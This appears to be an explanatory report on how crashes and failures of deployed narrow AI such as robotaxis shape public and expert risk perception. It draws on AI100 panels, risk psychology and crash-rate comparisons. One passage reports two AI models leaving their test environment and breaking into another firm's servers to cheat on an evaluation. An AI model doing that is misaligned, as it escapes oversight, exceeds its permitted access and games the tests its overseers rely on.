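# How Deployed Narrow Autonomous Systems Shape Public and Expert Perceptions of AI Risk

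## What the question is and which systems it concerns

Most people know artificial intelligence (AI) through self-driving cars, voice assistants and chatbots. Some of these products have failed in public, and a few of the cars have killed people. Researchers who study risk perception (how dangerous people judge something to be, which can differ from how often it does harm) want to know how broadly such failures affect people's judgments. A fatal crash may make people warier of one company's cars, and it may also make them warier of everything called AI, including far more capable systems that nobody has built yet.

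*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* gave an early and confident answer in September 2016. It came from the first panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that convenes a new panel of experts every five years. The seventeen-member panel, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, tried to picture a typical North American city in 2030. In the transport chapter, the panelists wrote that driverless travel would soon be commonplace. They thought it would be most people's first contact with an AI system that has a physical body, and that it therefore "will strongly influence the public's perception of AI". They cited no study for this claim and did not say whether the influence would help or hurt AI's reputation.

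They had a practical reason to care. Elsewhere in the report they warned that a society that approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion would make mistakes that slowed AI development or drove it underground, and that safety work would suffer. In Xconomy's *When Self-Driving Cars Turn Corner, Other Autos Become Irrelevant*, an interview from the same year, Stone named public confidence as one of the remaining barriers to driverless cars, along with cost, legislation and insurance.

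In its 2016 report, the first AI100 panel cited a prediction that self-driving cars would be in wide use by 2020, which did not happen. In 2021 a second panel reviewed the report and added notes wherever a comparison seemed instructive. The summary of those notes in *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and Berger, 2021) is mostly about harm. The first panel had tended to treat harms as possibilities and contrast them with a brighter future, but by 2021 many were "no longer hypothetical". The summary also notes that the two panels used words such as "bias", "privacy" and "safety" differently. In *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?*, the second panel conceded that the optimistic predictions about self-driving cars from five years earlier had "failed to materialize" because city streets demand exceptional safety, which made the problem harder and more expensive than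 engineers had expected.

The claim about a first encounter was doubtful from the start. The 2016 panelists themselves noted that robots had already entered people's homes, mainly as vacuum cleaners, and AI without a body reached far more people than cars did. The claim about influence remains, and it doesn't depend on the other two, because someone who has never ridden in a driverless car can still form a view of AI from news of a crash.

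The third panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published its report in November 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) gives the latter part of the report's title as "The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI", and driverless cars no longer come first. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve main points. None is about cars, but one is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The car industry's record was probably not the main reason these experts' views changed in the ten years since the first report.

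### Narrow systems, general AI and two kinds of car

A narrow system is an AI system for one task or a small set of tasks, such as driving or answering spoken requests. In 2016 the AI100 panel found no "general purpose" AI anywhere. It described the technologies of the day as "highly tailored to particular tasks", each the product of years of specialised research. General AI means AI that can do most intellectual tasks, whether or not it exists yet. Worries about catastrophe, or about people losing control of machines, concern general AI. The panel thought these worries were premature because no machine had lasting goals of its own and none seemed likely to have them soon.

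A driverless car and a general AI would both use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, but they need not have much else in common. When a car fails to notice a truck, the failure is good evidence about that car's vision and the company that tested it, but much weaker evidence about a system that writes software or proves theorems.

Chatbots fit this scheme badly. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they will attempt almost anything a user can put into words. That makes them much less narrow than a program that keeps a car in its lane, and a user could reasonably take one for an early form of general AI. The voice assistants of the 2010s were narrower because they could handle only a limited set of requests, though their makers have since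 begun adding language models to them.

Automated cars differ mainly in what the human has to do. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes while a person supervises and stays ready to take over. A driverless car has no such person, and a robotaxi is a driverless car that a passenger hires for a trip. The 2016 panel illustrated the difference with the two best-known projects of the time. Google's cars had covered more than 1.5 million miles and needed no human input, whereas Tesla's were only semi-autonomous. The panelists doubted that Tesla's approach could last. As drivers grow more confident in the car, they pay less attention to the road, so they are least reliable when they have to take over.

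Observers should learn different things from driver-assistance crashes and robotaxi crashes, because a robotaxi has no driver to share the blame. After a driver-assistance crash, they can blame the software, the driver, or the company that gave the driver too much confidence.

People, including experts, confuse semi-autonomous cars with autonomous ones. On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a truck. A few lines after calling Teslas semi-autonomous, the AI100 panelists described this death as the "first traffic fatality involving an autonomous car" (and dated it to June, when the news broke). If specialists can make this mistake, survey respondents asked about "self-driving cars" may well have Autopilot in mind, or a robotaxi, or both.

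### How the systems reached the public

Automation entered ordinary cars through features that few people would have called AI. According to the first panel, North American buyers could get lane-departure systems from 2004 and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, from 2005.

Voice assistants were more visible. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon released Alexa in 2014. In 2021 the second AI100 panel described such systems as nearly ubiquitous. It also noted that reviewers had found Google Duplex, a 2018 service that phoned restaurants to make bookings, both impressive and off-putting.

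Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 as a software update to cars that customers already owned. Driverless services took longer. In 2021 they ran in a few suitable places, such as Phoenix, Arizona, where the weather and roads are easy, and an area outside Beijing where remote drivers could take over through a 5G connection. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, started driverless service in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles two years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). In China, Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022.

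OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and chatbots then overtook everything else on this list. Generative AI, which produces text and images, reached 53% of the population within three years, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). Robotaxis have also grown fast, but from a far smaller base. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026. Even if 500,000 different people took those rides, they would make up fewer than two in every thousand Americans in a given week. Ten years after the AI100 forecast, most of the public still knows driverless cars secondhand.

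In early November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 US cities. On 14 October it had opened its service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Two weeks later it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Tesla, Zoox and Motional run or are building rival services.

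On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated intrusions into active work zones as an immediate threat to public safety. It also reports that Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in every market where it had offered them, without saying for how long, but kept its city-street service running.

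### Whose reputation changes, and in what way

A failure like this one can affect opinion of the system that failed (here, Waymo's cars), of other AI systems, and of AI in general, including systems that do not exist yet. Studies often measure only one of these. The other systems may be similar to the one that failed, such as a Zoox robotaxi, or very different, such as a program that reads X-rays. Researchers call it spillover when the behavior of one system changes how people judge another.

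When the news of Brown's death came out, Durbin (2016) warned in an Associated Press report that it could add to public apprehension about driverless cars before many of them were on the road. Brown's car was not driverless, so the worry was already that fear of one kind of system would spread to another. F&I Magazine's *AAA* (2018) reports that in surveys by the motorists' association AAA, the share of US drivers too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% to 73% around the time an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. But AAA's question was about riding in a car, so the answers cannot show whether anyone had changed their mind about AI.

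For a crash to count against AI in general, people also have to think of the car as AI, and they may not. In AI100's *SQ6. How has public sentiment towards AI evolved*, the 2021 panelists observed that popular culture treats Alexa as AI, while far fewer people know that satellite navigation, web search and spam filters use it. They also noted that the public cannot always tell whether a harm comes from AI, a company's business model or simpler software. People will therefore blame AI for some harms it didn't cause and fail to blame it for some that it did.

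Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had left their isolated test environment and broken into the servers of another firm, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. It would be hard to tell from a later poll how much of any rise in worry about AI in the second half of 2026 came from this incident and how much from the freeway ban.

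It also matters how perceptions change. People may worry more or less than before, worry about something different, or revise their estimate of how soon very capable AI will arrive. The 2021 panelists, for example, thought many members of the public had begun to move on from "Terminator and robot overlord fears" to discrimination, inequality and lost jobs, which need not mean that the amount of worry changed. One event can affect these kinds of change separately, and can raise awareness while barely changing attitudes. Fortune (2016) reported that awareness of self-driving technology rose by about 10 percentage points in one consultancy's surveys in the weeks after the news of Brown's death, while another firm found opinion little changed from a year earlier.

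A narrow system's record can mislead people most about the timing of AI progress. In 2021 a reasonable person could look at the stalled progress of driverless cars and conclude that AI as a whole was moving slowly. Language models then improved at a pace that, in the third panel's judgement, few people had predicted. Driverless cars had progressed slowly because they have to be safe on public streets, a constraint that programs that write text don't face.

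Suppose someone reads that a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck in broad daylight, and decides never to let a computer drive. The same reader becomes less afraid of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, because a machine that fails to detect a truck could not take over the world. Both conclusions follow from the belief that the machine is incompetent. That belief makes cars seem more dangerous and superintelligence less so, because the fear of superintelligence is about a machine that is extremely competent and has the wrong goals.

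A second reader of the same story focuses on the company, which sold a product that was not ready. People trusted it, and the authorities stepped in only after a death. This reader concludes that firms will handle far more powerful systems the same way, and so comes to fear both driverless cars and superintelligence more. People can also react differently to a good safety record. After fifty smooth robotaxi rides, a passenger may stop fearing the cars but start to suspect that machines will soon do most things better than people.

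Both readers are being reasonable, and the theory alone does not settle which of them is more typical. A survey that asked only "How worried are you about AI?" would show the first reader as calmer after the crash and the second as more alarmed. If the two kinds of reader were equally common, the average would stay the same even though the crash had changed both their minds.

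## Why one accident can change how a whole technology is judged

More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. Few of those deaths made news outside the victims' home towns, but Joshua Brown's did, after his Tesla hit a truck while on Autopilot. Decades before Autopilot existed, psychologists studying hazards such as nuclear power had developed an explanation for this kind of disproportionate attention. Researchers now use the same methods to study how people see AI.

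### How people rate hazards

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began asking people to rate hazards on numerical scales, which became the psychometric approach. In one study, risk experts, students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a civic club rated thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and whether scientists understand it. The four groups gave similar answers, and nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale.

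Slovic summed up this line of work in the journal *Science* in 1987. The scales overlapped heavily, since hazards seen as uncontrollable are usually also seen as catastrophic. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of scales that rise and fall together, reduced them to two main factors. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many at once. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood. Reactor accidents score high on both factors, and bicycles score low on both. Laypeople's judgments of risk depend most on dread, while experts' judgments follow the expected number of deaths more closely.

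The two-factor map is less precise than it first appeared. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. The nine psychometric scales explained about 82% of the variation in how risky people judged these sources to be, a high share for survey research. But one broad factor resembling dread accounted for most of this, and some of the scales meant to measure unfamiliarity correlated with it. *Public health crisis as a stress test*, a study of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, reports that controllability and voluntariness formed a third factor in half the cases. A driverless car changes those two characteristics more than any others for the person inside it.

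### What an accident tells people

Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do, so by their measure an accident matters in proportion to its number of victims. Slovic argued that people also treat an accident as information about future risks, and the amount of that information is the accident's signal value. A train wreck can kill many people but disturb few beyond their families and friends, because everyone knows roughly how trains fail. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people conclude that nobody understands the hazard and that worse accidents will follow.

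The availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, also makes people overreact to accidents, because people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. K is more often the third letter of an English word than the first, but most of Tversky and Kahneman's participants thought the opposite, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. Slovic's group found something similar when they told people that motor vehicles killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. People guessed too high for dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and too low for less dramatic ones such as diabetes.

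After a crash, people may be more afraid of a technology because the crash is easy to remember (availability), which is a bias, or because they learned something from it (signal value), which can be good evidence. The two are easy to confuse, but they should look different in opinion data. Fear due to availability should follow the amount of press coverage and fade as memory fades, while fear due to signal value should last until somebody shows that the lesson was wrong.

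### How the reaction spreads

Neither idea explains how one person's inference turns into a national reaction. Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) tried to explain this in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. They started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. The radiation it released will probably kill nobody, yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant and brought stricter rules and more public opposition to reactors everywhere. The team thought it might even have increased concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering, which have nothing to do with reactors. They did not test this suggestion, but it is the closest the founding texts come to claiming that a self-driving car crash could make people afraid of AI in general.

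Kasperson and colleagues borrowed their model from communications theory, in which a transmitter strengthens or weakens the signals it relays. In the model, people receive signals about a risk event by experiencing it or hearing about it. The signals then pass through "amplification stations", such as scientists, regulators, news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each station filters the signals, since nobody can attend to all of them, and interprets them, often with mental shortcuts such as the availability heuristic. People then attach values to the information, compare their interpretation with those of friends and colleagues, decide whether to tolerate the risk, and act or do nothing.

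A risk is more likely to seem greater as news of it spreads when coverage is heavy, when experts disagree in public, when reporters dramatize the event, and when it evokes strong symbols, as nuclear power evokes mushroom clouds. Balanced coverage may not help much. The physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which a message about a controversial topic changed in ways that amplified the risk as people passed it down a chain.

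Society then responds, and Kasperson and colleagues proposed four routes by which it does so:

- Individuals apply their shortcuts and values to what they have heard.
- Political and social groups take up the issue, and their members' views harden.
- People ask what the event signals about the future.
- The place, product or company acquires a stigma, and people avoid it.

The responses have further consequences, such as lost sales, new regulation, higher insurance costs and distrust of other technologies. People notice those too, and the cycle starts again. A response can also add to the danger. Kasperson and colleagues noted that after Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of operation.

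The team compared this spread to ripples in a pond, which reach the victims first, then the company, then the rest of the industry and sometimes other industries. In one of their examples, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers were delighted until worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, fell by more than 25%. Zoox would have the same reason to worry about Waymo's mistakes.

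The theory has an obvious weakness. It allows for society playing risks down as well as amplifying them, so it can fit any reaction after the fact. Kasperson and colleagues thought society had played down the risks of radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt. They called the framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict particular responses. *Social amplification of risk*, an early test using a database of 128 hazard events, concludes that social processes substantially shape an event's impacts, and that the amount of amplification depends systematically on the characteristics of the hazard. The framework therefore does more than label reactions, though it is still some way from forecasting them.

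Surveys taken before and after the Chernobyl accident also provide some direct evidence. McDaniels (1988) happened to survey people about nuclear power in early April 1986, a few weeks before the reactor exploded, and surveyed the same population again in late May. The samples were small, but attitudes changed in the ways that risk researchers would have predicted. Because the surveys covered only attitudes to nuclear power and the second came only a month after the accident, they cannot show how far such effects spread or how long they last.

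### How much safer a machine has to be

If people dread a hazard more when they cannot control it, we would expect them to hold a driverless car to a higher standard than a human driver. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) measured how much higher in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, in northern China. Half of them, chosen at random, were asked about human-driven cars and the rest about self-driving cars. Each person saw a series of possible death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether they would never accept it, find it hard to accept, find it easy to accept or fully accept it.

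The researchers counted the two most favorable answers as acceptance and fitted a curve of the form P = a + b·ln(f), where P is the share of people who accept a death rate f. Since fewer people accept higher rates, b is negative. Solving for f gives f = e^((P − a)/b), the death rate that a share P of people will accept. The researchers calculated this rate for human driving and for self-driving at the same P, then divided the human rate by the self-driving rate. On average, people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human driving.

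That ratio comes from comparing two groups who never saw each other's questions, and nobody had to name it, so respondents could not simply exaggerate their demands on machines. Still, the survey used a convenience sample in one city. In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the results were described as coming from a single survey and "not conclusive".

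*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, has since removed some of the doubt by repeating the survey in South Korea, with 549 usable responses. The average ratio for fatal crashes was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For crashes that only injured people, it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, so "four to five times" describes what people demanded for fatal crashes and is not a general rule.

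Liu and colleagues used police figures to put South Korea's road death rate at 8.5 a year per 100,000 people, or roughly 4,300 deaths in a population of about 51 million. If driverless cars replaced all of that driving, they would kill about 1,080 people a year if they were four times as safe and about 870 if they were five times as safe. A fleet that was only twice as safe would save more than 2,100 lives a year but still fall well short of the level of safety people said they wanted.

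Respondents' absolute standards were much stricter than that. Half of the Korean respondents would accept no more than 2.2 deaths per million people a year from self-driving cars, or about 110 nationwide. But half also rejected human driving above 10 deaths per million, and the actual rate is more than eight times that. People's stated limits seem to be partly wishes. The ratio between the limits for self-driving cars and human drivers is probably more reliable, since any wishful thinking should affect both.

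Liu and colleagues also looked for the reason behind the double standard. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver of average safety or an equally safe self-driving car. On ten-point scales, fear and dread averaged 6.3 for the self-driving car and 4.0 for the human driver, and trust was about a point lower for the car. Lower trust, not greater fear, statistically accounted for the students' reluctance to accept the car's risks. A similar study of 273 Korean students gave the same result, although fear did help explain why they were less willing to ride in the self-driving car.

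The team then described a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average human driver to another 120 Koreans. This group's trust, acceptance of risk and willingness to ride did not differ significantly from those of the students who had imagined a human driver, but their fear was still clearly higher, at 5.4 against 3.5. People may therefore accept a self-driving car with a good safety record well before they stop fearing it, though these participants were young, had only read a paragraph about a taxi, and had no experience of a self-driving car.

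Researchers disagree about what regulators should do with such numbers. Liu and colleagues discuss a 2017 estimate by the policy researchers Kalra and Groves that allowing driverless cars on the roads once they are just 10% safer than the average driver could save hundreds of thousands more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Liu and colleagues reply that such cars would still crash often, and that the public's reaction might put people off the technology and lead to more deaths in the long run. Whether early deployment saves lives overall depends heavily on how strongly the public reacts to the first crashes.

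### Two deaths on the same road

Suppose a driver looking at his phone kills a woman crossing the road at night. A week later, at the same place, a driverless car kills another pedestrian. The harm is the same, and neither victim agreed to the risk or could control it. But other people learn different things from the two deaths.

The town learns almost nothing about other drivers from the first death, because everyone already knows that people look at their phones, and most drivers were paying attention that night. After the second death, engineers may need weeks to work out why the software failed, and they may disagree. Kasperson and colleagues listed scientific disputes among the events that lead the public to believe experts do not understand a hazard. People can also blame the company and the regulator that let it operate. Kasperson and colleagues argued that the wider effects of an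 accident often depend less on the injuries than on whether people think institutions managed the risk properly.

The company may make things worse by pointing out, correctly, that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of regulators announcing that a contaminant in the water is a small risk compared with others. People may conclude that the regulators do not care about those who will be harmed.

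Much of the second death's signal value is justified. A fleet usually runs the same software, so a car that fails to recognize a pedestrian in the dark has probably revealed a fault that hundreds of others share, whereas the distracted driver's habits affect only his own driving. A death also matters more when there is little other data. US roads see roughly one death for every 80 million miles of driving. If a new fleet has its first death after 10 million miles, its observed death rate is eight times the human one. But a single event is very weak evidence of a rate, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one fifth of the human rate to about 45 times it. Such a death can reasonably make people much less sure that the cars are safe, but it isn't enough to be sure that they are dangerous.

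None of this reasoning applies easily to general AI, because general AI would not run the car's software. A person who becomes more afraid of general AI after the second death must be relying on something the car and general AI have in common, such as the industry that builds them or how hard it is for engineers to explain the decisions either one makes.

### Familiarity pulls the other way

The same theory also predicts the opposite. Kasperson and colleagues noted that direct experience of a risk can reassure people as well as alarm them, and gave driving as an example of reassurance. Cars kill over a million people a year worldwide, yet most people ride in them with little worry because nearly every trip they have taken ended well. Uneventful trips also show people what the hazard is like and how to manage it, which lowers its score on unfamiliarity. Driverless cars should likewise seem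 less risky as more people ride in them or see them every day. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers 64 studies, lists familiarity among the key influences on how people perceive AI risk. It also notes a lack of systematic research on how these perceptions form, so neither prediction has been tested much on AI.

After a run of crashes in early 2018, Greg Brannon of the motorists' association AAA said that any incident with an autonomous vehicle was "likely to shake consumer trust". But Kate Sampson of the ride-hailing firm Lyft expected people to accept driverless cars quickly, as they had accepted getting into strangers' cars. Both views appear in Insurance Journal's *How Safe Must Driverless Vehicles Be to Be Accepted?* (2018).

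### Where people place AI

How much an AI accident should frighten people depends partly on where AI falls on the psychometric scales of dread and unfamiliarity. In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards for *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Generative AI was by far the least familiar, averaging 4.5 out of 7 on the unfamiliarity scales, while the next highest, sharing information on social media, scored 3.6. Its dread score was close to those of phishing and password theft. But the workers rated it the second least risky of the seven, at 3.9, while malware and the two kinds of theft on the list scored above 6. Across the workers, perceived riskiness rose with dread and was almost unrelated to unfamiliarity.

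This finding fits Slovic's account, in which dread drives judgments of risk and unfamiliarity makes accidents more informative, but it conflicts with the assumption that people fear AI because it is strange. If Slovic's account is right, one bad event could have taught these workers a lot about generative AI in 2025, even though they did not yet fear it much. The setting may have lowered the dread score, though, because the workers were rating a list of cyber threats and few of them would have been thinking about machines that escape human control.

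In a US survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 40.3% saw generative AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% saw it as that risky for themselves. Using a chatbot without problems does little to reassure people who worry mainly about society.

People also judge a technology by its benefits, and an accident provides little information about those. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applied the psychometric model to a wide range of AI uses and imagined futures. Perceived benefit predicted people's overall judgment of these scenarios better than perceived risk did, according to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that the public gives risk half as much weight as benefit, while academic AI experts give it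 a third as much. A crash that raised everyone's sense of risk by the same amount would therefore lower experts' overall opinion of AI less than the public's.

### What each account implies for general AI

If signal value mainly drives opinion, worry should jump after particular events, and the size of the jump should depend more on what the event seems to mean than on how many people it killed. The jump should be largest for the product that failed, smaller for its competitors and smallest for general AI. Surveys will therefore have the most trouble detecting the effect on general AI, even if it is real. Worry about general AI should also rise more if an investigation blames management than if it blames a sensor, even for the same crash, because a lesson about technology companies applies equally to those trying to build general AI.

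If familiarity mainly drives opinion, fear of driverless cars should fall gradually, and first where the cars are common. Nobody has similar everyday experience with general AI, so worry about it will fall only if people see the cars as representative of AI as a whole. If they don't, fear of the cars can decline for years while worry about general AI rises for other reasons, such as the progress of chatbots.

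That kind of divergence would not settle which account is right, because it could equally happen if crashes frighten people only about cars. Timing is more useful. Familiarity would not easily explain a sudden rise in worry about AI just after a crash, in a month with no comparable AI news. Comparing groups also helps, since each account could be true of different people. Few people ride in robotaxis every week, but nearly everyone reads the news, so national polls would mostly reflect reactions to accidents, while polls in San Francisco or Phoenix would also reflect familiarity.

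The simple form of both accounts would be harder to defend if regular passengers turned out to be less afraid of driverless cars than other people and more worried about general AI. To show that riding caused the difference, researchers would need to have surveyed the passengers before their first trip, because people who choose to ride in a robotaxi may already have held those views.

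## What incident records show about deployed systems

To judge whether people overreact to driverless car crashes, researchers need to know how dangerous the cars are. For most of the past decade, the public evidence consisted of lists of incidents, which companies, state officials, journalists and volunteers compile for different purposes. These lists are good evidence of what can go wrong but poor evidence of how often it does, because each defines an incident differently and almost none includes the number of trips without one.

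### What gets into a record

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, keeps the most important incident list. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes in which the automation was running at impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before. The order covered 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

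The order is stricter for cars whose software does all the driving, including test cars with a safety driver on board, than for cars with driver assistance. Companies of both kinds have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit. Self-driving companies must also report any crash in which a vehicle is towed away. They file monthly reports on less serious crashes if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if their car was the only vehicle involved, or if their car struck another vehicle.

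The $1,000 limit dates from June 2025. Before then, a self-driving car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash under the order. That example comes from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of its own research. US car insurers fund the institute.

Any trend that spans June 2025 therefore mixes two definitions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that driverless cars' reported incidents per million miles fell from 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The miles they drove rose 3.3-fold, so the number of incidents still nearly doubled. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) gives a steeper fall for Waymo, from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.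 The cars have probably improved, but some of the fall must come from companies no longer having to report minor crashes.

The driver-assistance half of the list has a worse problem, which is that private owners drive these cars, so a manufacturer may never hear about a crash or may not learn that the system was on. Only some cars send data to the manufacturer over a mobile connection. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than its rivals because it knows about more of them. A ranking of manufacturers by number of reports may therefore reflect differences in their data links rather than in how often their cars crash.

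*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that companies had made 3,773 filings about self-driving cars by August 2026. Removing superseded versions, parking-lot incidents, duplicates and cars whose software was not confirmed to be driving left 2,668 separate incidents, and a closer reading of the descriptions left 2,450. Companies write those descriptions themselves, which seems to affect what can be learned from them. Jang had a language model judge from the descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the record of where the vehicles touched showed that the self-driving car had hit the other one, but the model identified only seven of these from the text.

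California's own crash reports go back to 2014 and cover damage of any amount. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crash Severity* points out that they include crashes that happened while a person was driving the test car. Anyone who counts them all as software crashes will blame the software for some human mistakes. Researchers at Berkeley have combined state and federal data in a public dashboard, which shows Waymo's crashes in California rising from 304 in 2024 to more than 590 in 2025.

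Two other records cover AI of every kind. Volunteers send news reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group them into numbered incidents. By 2025 there were more than a thousand. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to search the world's news for AI incidents and sort them. An event that no journalist covers is unlikely to appear in either.

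This makes both databases hard to use for studying public opinion. Suppose worry about AI rises in the months when the AI Incident Database grows fastest. Heavy press coverage would produce that pattern even if the number of harmful events stayed the same, because coverage both worries people and leads to more entries in the database.

The AI Incident Database also includes near misses and software anomalies that would not appear in police reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided its automated-vehicle incidents by the miles driven in California and got 1.67 per million miles, close to the national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. The similarity means very little because the incidents came from several places, the miles came only from California, and the two rates count different kinds of event.

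All the crash records leave out harm that involves no collision, so a patient could die because a driverless car blocked an ambulance and no crash report would record it. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to driverless car developers about "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews, including by driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances (quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026).

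### Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles

NHTSA does not collect mileage. It describes its crash-reporting order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and says it did not design the program for comparing technologies. People still make such comparisons. The safety campaign SAVE-US counted at least 14 crashes in 800,000 miles of Tesla's Robotaxi service, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Poll*. That is about one crash every 57,000 miles.

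*Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) compares an earlier tally of nine Robotaxi crashes in about 500,000 miles with the rate for American drivers, who have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. On these figures, Robotaxis seem to crash almost nine times as often as people. Jacobs also allowed for crashes that people never report, which raises the human rate to one per 200,000 miles, and still found that people crashed much less often.

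Reported Robotaxi crashes aren't directly comparable to police-reported human crashes because they can include collisions too minor for a police report. Of the 736 self-driving crashes that IIHS studied, only 22% were serious enough that a reasonable person would probably have called the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would be that serious, or 3.9 per million miles.

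The human figure also counts each crash once, however many cars are involved. When two human drivers collide, the national statistics record one crash and include both drivers' miles in the denominator, but a crash between a Robotaxi and a human driver is divided by the Robotaxi's miles alone. A fair human figure would be how often a car is in a police-reported crash per million miles it drives, preferably in cities like those where robotaxis operate.

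IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million. This was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same areas, which implies that human drivers had about 4 such crashes per million miles, or one every 250,000 miles.

Injury crashes provide a second check, because the two sets of records differ less in what they count as an injury crash. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports that two of the 14 crashes caused minor injuries. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, after adjusting for unreported crashes.

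| What the rate counts | Tesla Robotaxi, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Every reported Robotaxi crash, against police-reported crashes nationwide | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| Crashes a reasonable person would report, per car, against drivers in Waymo's cities | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Crashes with an injury, against drivers in Austin | 2.5 | 3.25 |

Using the 22% share removes the ninefold gap, but it does not show that Robotaxis are as safe as human drivers. That share comes from other companies' crashes between 2021 and 2024, when firms had to report smaller crashes than they do now. The right share for Tesla, whose service began in June 2025, is probably higher. With 43%, the highest share in Jang's study, Robotaxis would crash nearly twice as often as people. Each car also had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat during the period Jacobs covered, so the record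 reflects the software plus a person ready to step in. The mileage is an outsider's figure that no regulator has checked.

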